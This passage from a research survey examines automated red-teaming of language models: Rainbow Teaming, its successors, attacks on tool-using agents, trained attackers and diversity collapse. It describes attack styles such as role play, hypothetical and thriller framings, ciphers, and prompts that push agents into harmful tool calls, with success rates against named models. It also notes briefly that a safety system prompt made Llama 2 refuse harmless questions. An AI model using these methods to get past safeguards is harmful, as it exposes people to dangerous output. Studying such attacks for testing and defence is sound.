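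Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. In a hard test with very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in only 65 per cent of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. Rainbow Teaming reduces this problem by asking the judge twice in each order and taking a majority vote. A judge that always picked the first answer would split its four votes evenly, so neither prompt would win a majority.

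Voting does not remove random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models often picked a winner between answers they scored almost equally, and often picked a different winner when they judged the pair again. Suppose a candidate and an elite are equally harmful, so that each of the four votes is a coin flip. If the candidate needs at least three votes, it replaces the elite about 31 per cent of the time. An archive can therefore keep changing after it has stopped improving, so the continued replacements that Samvelyan and colleagues observed are weak evidence of progress.

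Comparisons can also be inconsistent across three or more prompts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because each candidate is compared only with the current elite, a cell could hold each of these prompts in turn and then return to the first. The same paper reports that pairwise judges are more easily swayed by length and tone, while judges that score one response at a time are more vulnerable to responses that exploit the scoring. Neither type is clearly better for a long search, and a tester can learn more by having a separate judge evaluate the final archive, as Samvelyan and colleagues did.

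### Success rates on the models of 2023 and 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each target, with 2,000 iterations per run. GPT-4 then judged the responses to the 100 prompts in each final archive.

| Target model | Approximate success rate of the final archive |
|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 92% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 98% |

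The Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were no more resistant than the small one, and attacks on them succeeded at rates of 90 per cent or higher. The Llama 2 models were among the safest openly available models of their time, but they are now old.

The percentages describe only the prompts that the search kept. Each iteration handled a batch of prompts, whose size the paper gives as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so a run produced 32,000 or 64,000 candidates. About a quarter failed the similarity filter, leaving an average of roughly 240 to 490 attempts per cell, with more for the difficult cells. A 92 per cent success rate therefore means that in about 92 of the 100 cells, the best of several hundred attempts worked. The share of all attempts that worked could be far lower, and the 92 per cent figure is not comparable with the success rate on a fixed test set.

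The success rate also depended on the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The main experiment used no system prompt. Adding an older Llama 2 prompt that stressed safety lowered the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92 to 51 per cent. Meta had withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

Success was much rarer when the search had to obtain specific harmful responses. Samvelyan and colleagues used the search to write ten prompts, one in every style, for each of the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They counted a prompt as successful if any of four responses was harmful. Of the 1,000 prompts, 66 succeeded according to Llama Guard, covering 41 behaviours, but only eight succeeded according to the benchmark's own classifier, covering seven. PAIR, with the same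 model writing its attacks, made 2,000 prompts but had only 14 successes on 11 behaviours according to Llama Guard, and one success according to the benchmark's classifier.

The cells in the main experiment were easier because they were broad. A prompt filed under fraud could ask for any kind of fraud, so the search could settle on whichever request the target handled worst. A high success rate over broad categories is therefore weak evidence of how the target would respond to a particular dangerous request. The larger grid may also have left fewer attempts for each cell.

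In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the method on fixed HarmBench requests against ten newer models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 73.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These rates can't be compared directly with the original results because the requests were fixed and the judge was different.

### What the stored prompts contribute

The archive helps the search only if old prompts help it find new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method. In one version, the attacker ignored the archive and wrote each candidate from scratch for a risk category before applying the style. In another, the attacker always aimed a new prompt at its parent's cell, so each cell developed in isolation. The full method had a higher success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B than either version.

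The first comparison shows that revising existing prompts works better than starting from scratch. The second shows that prompts from one category also help find attacks in others, because an attack that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. These comparisons are better evidence for the archive than the main reported success rates because they keep the target and the attacker the same.

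A second application, which shows the effect on coverage, searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered wrongly. The grid sorted questions by ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten ranges of length. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model also answered each question, and a question scored 1 if a judge decided that it was factual and that the larger model's answer was better. The program stored any other question with a score of 0.1 if its cell was empty, as a possible stepping stone, and otherwise discarded it.

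| Measure | Full method | Without stepping stones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cells filled | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mean score | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Without the archive, the gaps were mostly among short questions. The attacker's only instruction about length was to lengthen or shorten the question, so it could probably reach a very short question more easily by repeatedly shortening a stored one.

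The filled cells include questions the target answered correctly, so 0.97 is not a failure rate. Each stored question scored either 1 or 0.1. If the mean score is an average over filled cells, about 90 per cent of the questions in the full archive exposed an error, compared with about 77 per cent without stepping stones. The archive therefore helped the search find errors as well as fill cells.

The method also worked on a grid of cyberattack tactics and prompt lengths. An automatic evaluation classified every prompt in the archive as malicious for all four targets, though human experts agreed on fewer of them.

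### How one attack can fill many cells

The risk categories overlap, and so do the styles. A request for help with an online scam could count as fraud, criminal planning or cybercrime, and the same prompt might count as both role play and a hypothetical. A single successful attack can therefore spread through the grid with only slight changes. The similarity filter in step 4 is meant to prevent this, and Samvelyan and colleagues measured the effect of removing it.

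| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio measures how much smaller a file of all the prompts becomes when a standard program compresses it. Repeated text compresses well, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Removing the filter raised the archive's success rate but made its prompts far more alike. Both archives had 100 cells, so the number of successful cells would also have been higher for the more repetitive one.

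An unfiltered archive can still be informative. If nearly the same text works in dozens of cells, the target has a weakness that does not depend on the topic, and the developer should know about it. But a tally of successful cells would count this one weakness dozens of times.

The filter catches only some repetition. It compares a candidate only with its parent, not with the other 99 elites, so two prompts from the same parent can each differ from it while resembling each other. It also measures similarity with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, so a close paraphrase can pass.

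*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) measured how much similarity remained among Rainbow Teaming's successful attacks. It used Rainbow Teaming as a comparison method against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and pooled 1,024 attacks from several runs. About 66 per cent succeeded, but grouping the successes by embedding similarity produced an average of only 33 groups, or about 20 successful attacks per group. Some repetition was inevitable because every run filled the same grid, and a stricter definition of similarity would have produced more groups. Even so, there were far fewer different attacks than successful prompts.

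### What a filled cell shows

As in other quality-diversity searches, a successful prompt in one cell cannot replace a weaker prompt in another. Because the search favours weak cells, the weaker prompt also gets more chances to improve. Zymet and colleagues' adaptive method does not protect weak categories in this way.

Each cell holds only the most effective prompt the search found, so the archive doesn't show how often other prompts in that cell would succeed. Suppose the target fails on half of all prompts in one cell and on one in 100 in another. With 300 independent attempts in each cell, the search would almost certainly find a failure in the first and would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one in the second. If it found both, the two cells would look the same in the archive, although ordinary users would encounter the first problem 50 times as often. To tell them apart, a tester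 has to write a new sample of prompts for each cell and measure the failure rate.

A cell without a success is also hard to interpret, because the target may be robust there or the attacker may be poor at that style. Several hundred failed attempts would be strong evidence of robustness if they were independent, but they often descend from the same few parents and come from the same attacker.

The stored response is another source of error. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, but the judge compares a candidate's new response with the one the program saved when the elite entered the archive. A prompt that once drew an unusually harmful response can keep its cell because of that one response. Running each elite several times at the end would show which failures recur.

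### Costs and stated limitations

For each batch, Rainbow Teaming calls the attacker twice, the target once and the judge four times. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore takes 14,000 batched calls, more than half of them to the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues had access to 128 to 256 A100 graphics processors, and a run typically took about two days, though they often shortened this by running more calls in parallel. A judge accurate enough to need only one call would reduce the total by 43 per cent. Testers can also collect more prompts from each run by keeping earlier versions of the archive, which contain prompts that were later replaced.

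Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their search is more expensive than simpler attacks and poorly suited to obtaining one particular response, such as a false news story about a named person. They think both limitations partly protect against misuse, which is also why they withheld the instructions they gave the attacker.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose the grid's features and categories in advance and wrote separate examples by hand to teach the attacker each style, so adding a style takes human work. If the search happens to find a new kind of attack, the program files it under the label requested for that prompt, and a stronger prompt with the same label may later replace it. The grid's size also limits how many prompts the final archive can hold. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest adding features or storing several prompts in each cell, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) later did the latter.

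## Archives with other cells, other contents and trained attackers

In Rainbow Teaming, people choose the categories in advance, and each cell of the grid holds one prompt. A general-purpose language model rewrites the prompts, and the target is a chatbot that can only reply. Later methods keep the grid, or the idea behind it, but change some of these features.

### Many prompts in one cell

*RainbowPlus* keeps every prompt that scores well enough, not just the strongest one in each cell. In each iteration, the attacker writes 20 candidates for one cell, and a filter drops those whose wording is too similar. The judge estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and every candidate that scores above 0.6 is added to the prompts already in the cell.

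With so many stored prompts, pairwise judging becomes impractical. Comparing 20 candidates with 100 stored prompts could take 2,000 comparisons, while scoring each candidate separately takes 20 judgements. A threshold also avoids the stagnation that Samvelyan and colleagues saw with separate scores, because a new prompt no longer has to outscore an old one. The search can still exploit the judge's errors. *RainbowPlus* used a small version of Llama Guard 3 during the search and a larger version to measure success, and two models from the same family may share errors.

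The main experiment ran 1,000 iterations against each of four open models, starting from prompts in six public datasets. The final archives held an average of 6,370 to 10,418 prompts, depending on the target. Each run generated about 20,000 candidates, so roughly a third to a half passed the threshold. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 70 to 76 per cent of the stored prompts succeeded, compared with 36 to 47 per cent for Rainbow Teaming in the same study. This comparison probably understates what Rainbow Teaming can do. Samvelyan and colleagues had reported about 92 per cent for it against the closely related Llama 3-Instruct 8B, but they used a 70-billion-parameter attacker and twice as many iterations, while the attacker in this study had three billion parameters.

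The larger archive is not necessarily more diverse. Calculating self-BLEU for thousands of prompts required too much computation, so the study measured it on a reduced archive with only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. That archive was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's on three of the four targets and somewhat less varied on average on the fourth, Gemma-2-9B. The measurement leaves out all the other prompts, so the hundred or so in a typical cell could be different attacks or rewordings of the same one.

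*RainbowPlus* also reports an average success rate of 81.1 per cent on HarmBench requests across 12 models, compared with 77.2 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that explores strategies on its own. Almost all of the difference comes from one old model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Without it, the averages are 81.3 and 80.9 per cent.

Ruby Teaming, which Han, Bhardwaj and Poria published in 2024, adds a memory of past mutations to Rainbow Teaming. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes this memory as a third dimension of the archive, beside risk and style, that keeps track of more of the successful attacks. Wang, Xue and colleagues ran both methods against three open models on a grid of 154 cells. Against Llama-3.1-8B, Ruby Teaming filled 58 per cent of the cells and Rainbow Teaming 40 per cent. Against Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 82 and 66 per cent. Against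 Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged 54 and 46 per cent, but Ruby Teaming's results varied so much between runs that this difference means little. The memory seems to help, though less reliably than the averages suggest.

### Evolving strategies instead of sentences

In the methods above, a language model rewrites whole prompts, and the result may not use the requested style. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) instead evolves a short description of the attack, which names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. There are six strategies, such as role play or a hypothetical, and six encodings, such as plain text or a simple letter-substitution cipher. A program assembles the prompt from templates, so its strategy and encoding are known exactly without a classifier.

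Mutation changes one or more parts of the description, and crossover combines parts of two. The archive sorts prompts by main strategy, encoding and six ranges of length, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. It does not sort them by risk category, because every prompt contains the same generic request for help with something harmful.

The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells, which may reflect the design of the grid more than the quality of the search. Because the request and templates are fixed, the strategy and encoding largely determine the prompt's length, so many cells may be impossible to reach. The number of filled cells also equals the number of possible pairs of strategy and encoding. Adding length as a feature multiplied the number of cells by six but added little variation.

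The judge looked for refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response, and 0.8 or 1 for compliance. The results differed by target:

- GPT-4o-mini reached 0.8 with hypothetical or multi-turn framings combined with the cipher.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.8 with direct requests in the cipher, and with multi-turn framing in altered spelling.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4 with any strategy.

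These are all older models. Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge was wrong about 12 per cent of the time, mostly because it scored ambiguous responses as refusals. A response that misreads the cipher may also contain no refusal phrase, and a request with no specific topic gives the target little chance to produce anything dangerous. The scores are therefore better evidence of how each model refuses than of what harm it would help with.

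Claude's scores also show a general weakness of archives. If every response earns 0.4, no candidate can replace an elite, so the search cannot improve on the elites it has. Mitra does not claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

It is unclear how much evolution contributed, because each main run evaluated 900 prompts (30 in each of 30 generations), enough to try every pair of strategy and encoding 25 times. Evolution should matter more in a space too large to list. *AgenticRed* (2026) searches such a space by having a language model program entire red-teaming systems, but its archive keeps the best performers overall and doesn't reserve places for different kinds of system.

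### Attacks on agents that use tools

An agent can agree to a harmful request and still fail to carry it out, because it calls the wrong tool or lacks permission. *T-MAP* (2026) therefore judges what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Its archive has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight risk categories, such as property loss and data leakage, and eight attack styles. Each cell stores a prompt and the full record of the agent's tool calls. A judge assigns that record to one of four levels: refusal, tool error, partial success, or a fully realised attack.

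Each iteration begins with a parent from a cell where attacks have worked well and a destination cell chosen at random. One model examines why the parent succeeded and why the destination's current elite fell short. The attacker uses this diagnosis to write a new prompt. It also consults a graph that records how often one tool call has successfully followed another, and the reasons for each success or failure. For example, the graph might show that an agent usually manages to save a file after listing a folder but often fails if it skips that step. After the agent acts on the new prompt, the program updates the graph. The new prompt replaces the elite if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two records directly.

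The main experiment tested an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each method generated 300 prompts per environment, fewer than five per cell. The closest comparison was a Rainbow Teaming-style search that rewrote successful prompts for new cells without analyzing the tool calls.

| Average over five environments | T-MAP | Rainbow-style search |
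|---|---|---|
| Cells with a fully realised attack | 57.8% | 32.5% |
| Cells where the agent refused | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| Distinct successful sequences of tool calls | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Self-BLEU of the stored prompts (lower is more varied) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

*T-MAP* counts distinct sequences of calls separately because, as in Rainbow Teaming, one attack in different styles could fill many cells. T-MAP succeeded in about 37 of 64 cells and the simpler search in about 21, and each had roughly 0.6 distinct sequences per successful cell. T-MAP therefore found more distinct sequences because it succeeded in more cells, and its successes were not noticeably more varied from one cell to the next. Two sequences count as distinct even if they differ by a single call, so the number of substantially different attacks could be lower.

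Removing the graph cut the rate of realised attacks from 58.4 to 45.7 per cent and nearly doubled the share of tool errors. Removing the diagnosis instead cut the rate to 49.8 per cent and increased refusals.

Four people rated each of 96 records, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the judge's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experiments ran in sandboxes, though, without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real products require, so real agents would probably carry out fewer of these attacks.

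### Training attackers to fill a requested cell

All these searches improve the archive but not the attacker model. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) varies the attacker's instructions by adding personas of expert red-teamers and ordinary users to the rewriting step. Wang and colleagues' Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT) trains the attacker instead. Its grid combines the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3 with 11 styles, the ten from Rainbow Teaming plus a plain request.

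The attackers start as copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first learn from example prompts labelled with a risk and style, so that they can write a prompt for a requested cell. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for prompts that work and also belong in that cell. For risk category c and style s, the reward is the average over the target's responses of

P(c | prompt, response) · P(s | prompt) · P(unsafe)

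Llama Guard supplies the first and third probabilities, and a language model acting as a style judge supplies the second. Suppose the program requests fraud with slang. A prompt with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 receives their product, 0.36, as its reward. A prompt that draws a more harmful response about fraud but contains almost no slang might have values of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.95, and receive only 0.038. An attacker can therefore no longer get a high reward for every request by repeating the same attack.

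The grid also serves as a replay buffer, a store of past attempts that the attackers train on again. Each cell has its own space, and a full cell drops its lowest-scoring prompt when a higher-scoring one arrives. An ordinary buffer that keeps the highest-scoring prompts overall can fill up with a few kinds of attack. About half of the training steps use a stored prompt, and the rest use a new one.

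QDRT divides the styles among four attackers. Every 400 steps, it measures which styles each attacker produces most and reassigns the styles to match. Wang and colleagues divide the work by style because a style that works for one risk often works for others.

The QDRT paper compares its method with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that rewards only success, and with GFlowNets, which train an attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. QDRT uses GFlowNet training internally, so the second comparison keeps the underlying algorithm the same. The QD-score below is the sum of the elites' unsafety scores over all cells, with a maximum of 154.

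| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: QD-score, coverage | Gemma-2-9B: QD-score, coverage | Qwen2.5-7B: QD-score, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| Labelled examples only | 64.0, 75% | 66.3, 83% | 101.1, 82% |
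| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

Averaged over the three targets, QDRT achieved relative increases of 26 per cent in QD-score and 28 per cent in coverage over GFlowNets. The gain in QD-score came almost entirely from filling more cells, with attacks of about the same strength. The average elite score, which is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells, was 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets against Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 against Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 against Qwen. Coverage here includes cells whose best prompt scores poorly, so it is not a failure rate.

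The row for labelled examples helps to explain the gain, because it shows that an attacker trained to write for a requested cell matched or exceeded the coverage of GFlowNets before any reinforcement learning. The benefit of several specialised attackers is less certain. Against Gemma, coverage was 96 per cent with two attackers and 98 per cent with four or eight, and the QD-score rose from 91.3 with two to 99.6 with eight, but Wang and colleagues did not include a version with a single attacker trained on requested cells. In tests on smaller targets, the method did worse without the cell-based reward, and worse still when an ordinary buffer replaced the grid.

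The comparison with the two archive methods is less fair. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from the raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers started from a version that PAIR had already strengthened. Wang and colleagues also assigned prompts to cells by the judges' labels, so a prompt that Rainbow Teaming wrote for one cell could count towards another.

A more serious concern is that the same judges are used in both the reward and the final score. If the style judge mistakes a certain word for slang, QDRT can learn to use that word and receive credit for filling slang cells, whereas the other methods are not trained on the style judge's verdicts. To check this, Wang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles of the finished prompts. QDRT's scores fell by between 2 and 10 per cent, but it remained well ahead. Its lead over GFlowNets rose from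 22.0 to 24.5 points against Llama and from 16.9 to 18.2 against Gemma, but fell from 28.9 to 25.6 against Qwen.

This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one style judge. But the new model relabelled only the styles. Llama Guard still supplied the risk labels and the unsafety scores, two of the three factors in the reward, so an attacker that had learned to exploit Llama Guard would keep its advantage in the new scores.

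### Groups that form during the search

In all the grids above, people choose the categories. Shelar and Desell instead use an evolutionary technique called speciation, in which the program groups similar prompts into species. It usually picks parents by species, so that one successful species cannot dominate the search. A species that goes seven generations without improving can no longer supply parents.

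Grouping prompts requires a measure of similarity and a rule for forming groups, and Shelar and Desell tested two of each. Their first measure was the distance between the prompts' embeddings from MiniLM, a small model. The second used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. For example, "A dog is asleep on the sofa" implies "An animal is on the sofa", but not the reverse. This measure counts two prompts as similar if each appears to imply the other.

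The first grouping rule, leader-follower, compares a new prompt with the strongest member of each species and adds it to the species with the closest match if the distance is below a threshold. The second, a version of the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, links prompts that lie close together in dense areas and makes each connected set a species, so a species can contain a long chain of prompts whose ends have little in common.

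They first sorted 3,139 prompts from earlier runs, using a distance threshold of 0.10. To identify off-topic members, they traced each prompt to its original seed, used another embedding model to compare it with the seeds, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand.

| Similarity measure and rule | Species | Prompts left ungrouped | Largest species, as a share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
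|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings, density | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Inference, leader-follower | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Inference, density | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

The inference model linked fewer pairs of prompts than the embeddings did, but some of its links joined different topics. Under the density rule, a few such links were enough to merge whole topics into one very large species. Leader-follower limited this merging because every member of a species had to be close to its leader.

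Embeddings also had this problem. Under the density rule, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the largest species from 14 to 96 per cent of the grouped prompts. At 0.30, only one species remained. A small change in the threshold, which has no obvious correct value, can therefore put a varied population into a single group.

Shelar and Desell then ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run and the same 50 starting prompts. They also ran a search without species. Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored the responses.

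| Search | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Inference, leader-follower | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Inference, density | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | not applicable | 0.60 |

The density rule looks better, but the evidence is weak because both 95 per cent intervals include zero. Its estimated advantage in mean score was 0.050 with embeddings (interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with the inference model (−0.004 to 0.315). These estimates cover only the two grouping rules, so they do not show whether either rule beats a search without species.

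Configurations with more species did not produce more varied attacks. The strongest prompts became more alike over time in every configuration, and neither rule consistently slowed this loss of diversity. With embeddings, the leader-follower rule ended with 89 species and the density rule with 55, yet the density rule's top prompts were estimated to be slightly more diverse, with an interval for the difference that again included zero. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, group structure, semantic diversity and topic coverage together.

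### Fixed categories or learned groups

The main advantage of fixed categories is that they reveal gaps. A tester with 154 named cells can list the ones a search missed and repeat the test on another model. When a search instead ends with 55 species, the tester can't list what it missed because nobody knows how many there should have been, and the species from one run may not match those from the next.

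Wang and colleagues also argue that prompts can be far apart in an embedding space without being meaningfully different attacks, and that distance thresholds are hard to choose. The collapse into one species at slightly higher thresholds supports the second point. But fixed categories also depend on arbitrary choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their QD-scores, but they did not test by how much. Mitra's length feature shows that a designer can easily add cells that mean little.

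Learned groups let a new kind of attack form its own group before anyone has named it, but so far this benefit is mostly theoretical. In the online runs, Shelar and Desell labelled strong prompts by the topics of the 50 starting prompts, so their topic counts cannot show whether the search found topics outside that list. Their species depend only on the text of the prompt. An earlier version of their search included features of the response, which give more information about how the target fails but tie the groups to one target and one judge.

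The two approaches can work together: fixed cells could show which risks and styles a search has reached, and similarity groups within each cell could show how many different attacks it holds. Leader-follower would be the safer rule for forming these groups because it does not build long chains. In the *RainbowPlus* archives, this grouping would help distinguish a cell with a hundred different attacks from one with a hundred versions of the same attack.

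## Rewarding a trained attacker for novelty

A trained attacker can also produce varied prompts without a grid if its reward includes a bonus for prompts unlike those it has already written. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers only for success. Such attackers tend towards diversity collapse, in which their output narrows to a few kinds of attack as training proceeds. The novelty bonus began as a way to correct this.

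### Measuring diversity collapse

Tava measured the collapse in three training runs that replicated an earlier Microsoft study. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, wrote attacks for harmful requests from AdvBench. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model. After every two updates to the attacker, the target trained on the attacks that had worked, so that it would refuse them.

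The attacker learned by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each request it wrote 16 attacks, and each attack earned 1 if the judge called the response harmful and 0 if not. The training then compared each attack with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Four near-copies of one attack would each get the same advantage as four different attacks.

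To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests it did not train on, once before training and again after every update. Spread is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, divided by that average for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread. Tava scored the success of these attacks against the original version of the target, so the target's training doesn't affect the figures.

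| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Spread after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Spread after 24 updates, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The attackers lost 37 to 39 per cent of their spread while becoming far more successful. By the end, at least one of the eight attempts at each request succeeded, so a tester who looked only at success would have missed the loss of spread. In two of the runs, the spread first rose to as much as 1.66 times its starting value and then fell.

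Part of the decline comes from length. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer texts were closer together in the embedding space even before training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the loss of diversity shrank to between 28 and 32 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals for the fraction of diversity remaining all lie below 1, which supports a real decline, but they all extend above 0.75, the threshold Tava had set for calling an attacker less diverse. Tava added the length comparison after designing the study.

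The early stop is another reason for caution. Tava ended training after 24 updates, partly because of the budget, just after seeing that all three runs were below the threshold. The spread fluctuated during training, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in the first run, so stopping at a low reading can exaggerate the loss. Tava also did not score the held-out test requests.

The kind of attack changed too. An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes but 63 per cent of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. At the final update, its share was 79 per cent in the first run, 63 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third, where the successes were divided among several families. The third run still lost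 as much embedding spread as the others, so an attacker can apparently keep several kinds of attack while its versions of each become more alike.

### Why the attacker narrows

One possible cause is the target's training, which might leave only a few attacks that still work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by training three more attackers. One faced a target that kept learning, as before, one faced a fixed target, and one faced a learning target but trained at half the usual attacker learning rate.

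| Measure | Learning target | Fixed target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of test attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker with a fixed target narrowed first, so the collapse does not require the target to be trained. Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates. Halving the learning rate delayed it further, but that attacker also succeeded less often. Each condition had only one run, and two attackers differed by 0.16 in spread at the second update, when their settings were still identical. Small differences between the columns are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

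Tava also found that, in all 72 updates of the three original runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks from the same update. In the new runs, an attack whose closest predecessor had succeeded was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one whose closest predecessor had failed. Training on success therefore favours a narrower group of attacks at each update, and similar attacks are then more likely to succeed.

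By the end of the run with a learning target, 83 to 88 per cent of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded about 62 per cent of the time. Attacks with other openings, which the attacker had largely stopped using, still succeeded about 52 per cent of the time.

This account is based on associations, because Tava did not change the reward in any run or measure how each update altered the probability of a given attack. The follow-up suggests that rewarding differences between attacks might prevent the collapse, but does not test this.

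### Why more randomness is not enough

The study that Tava replicated did test two remedies, both of which make the attacker's word choice more random. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with GRPO against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their best attacker, which could send several messages, succeeded on 90 to 91 per cent of requests. But the single-message attacker they examined for variety nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

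Both remedies act on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or word pieces). When the attacker's average entropy fell below a limit, the first added a bonus for entropy in the opening five tokens, where the attacker sets up its approach. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), adjusts how much individual tokens influence training so that overall entropy stays steady. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks for each test request.

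| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed little, and its attacker kept writing thrillers. The entropy bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the success rate by about ten points. However, when Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the attacker had switched from thrillers to documentaries, screenplays and training courses, which hide the request in a harmless scenario in much the same way. Raising the maximum strength of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

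The failure makes sense because a model can choose each word of a story fairly freely and still tell the same story every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to measure variety in strategy. They propose rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, or giving the attacker several sets of instructions, but tested neither.

The narrowness may also have weakened the targets they trained. A target trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker gave harmful responses to only 4.7 per cent of HarmBench requests, but to 24 per cent of the prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by users. A target trained with a rival method gave harmful responses to 10.3 per cent of the DAN prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training against one kind of attack might explain the difference between the two targets, though the training methods also differ in other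 ways.

### The curiosity objective

Hong and colleagues addressed the problem with curiosity-driven red-teaming, which compares each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker has written so far in training and rewards the attacker when the new one is different. The method borrows from curiosity-driven exploration, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It therefore resembles novelty search, except that it also rewards successful attacks.

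The attacker receives an input z, such as three ordinary instructions and a blank space for a fourth, and writes a prompt x. The target returns a response y. Training maximises the average value of

R(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_W · B_words(x) + λ_M · B_meaning(x)

- **Success.** R(y) is the judge's estimate of the probability that the response is toxic.
- **Closeness to a reference model.** KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker π has moved from π_ref, the language model from which it started. This is the penalty for straying from ordinary language. Hong and colleagues gave it a weight β of only 0.001.
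- **Entropy.** π(x|z) is the probability that the attacker would write this prompt, so −log π(x|z) is large for prompts it seldom writes. This term makes the attacker less predictable. Its weight λ_E was 0.01.
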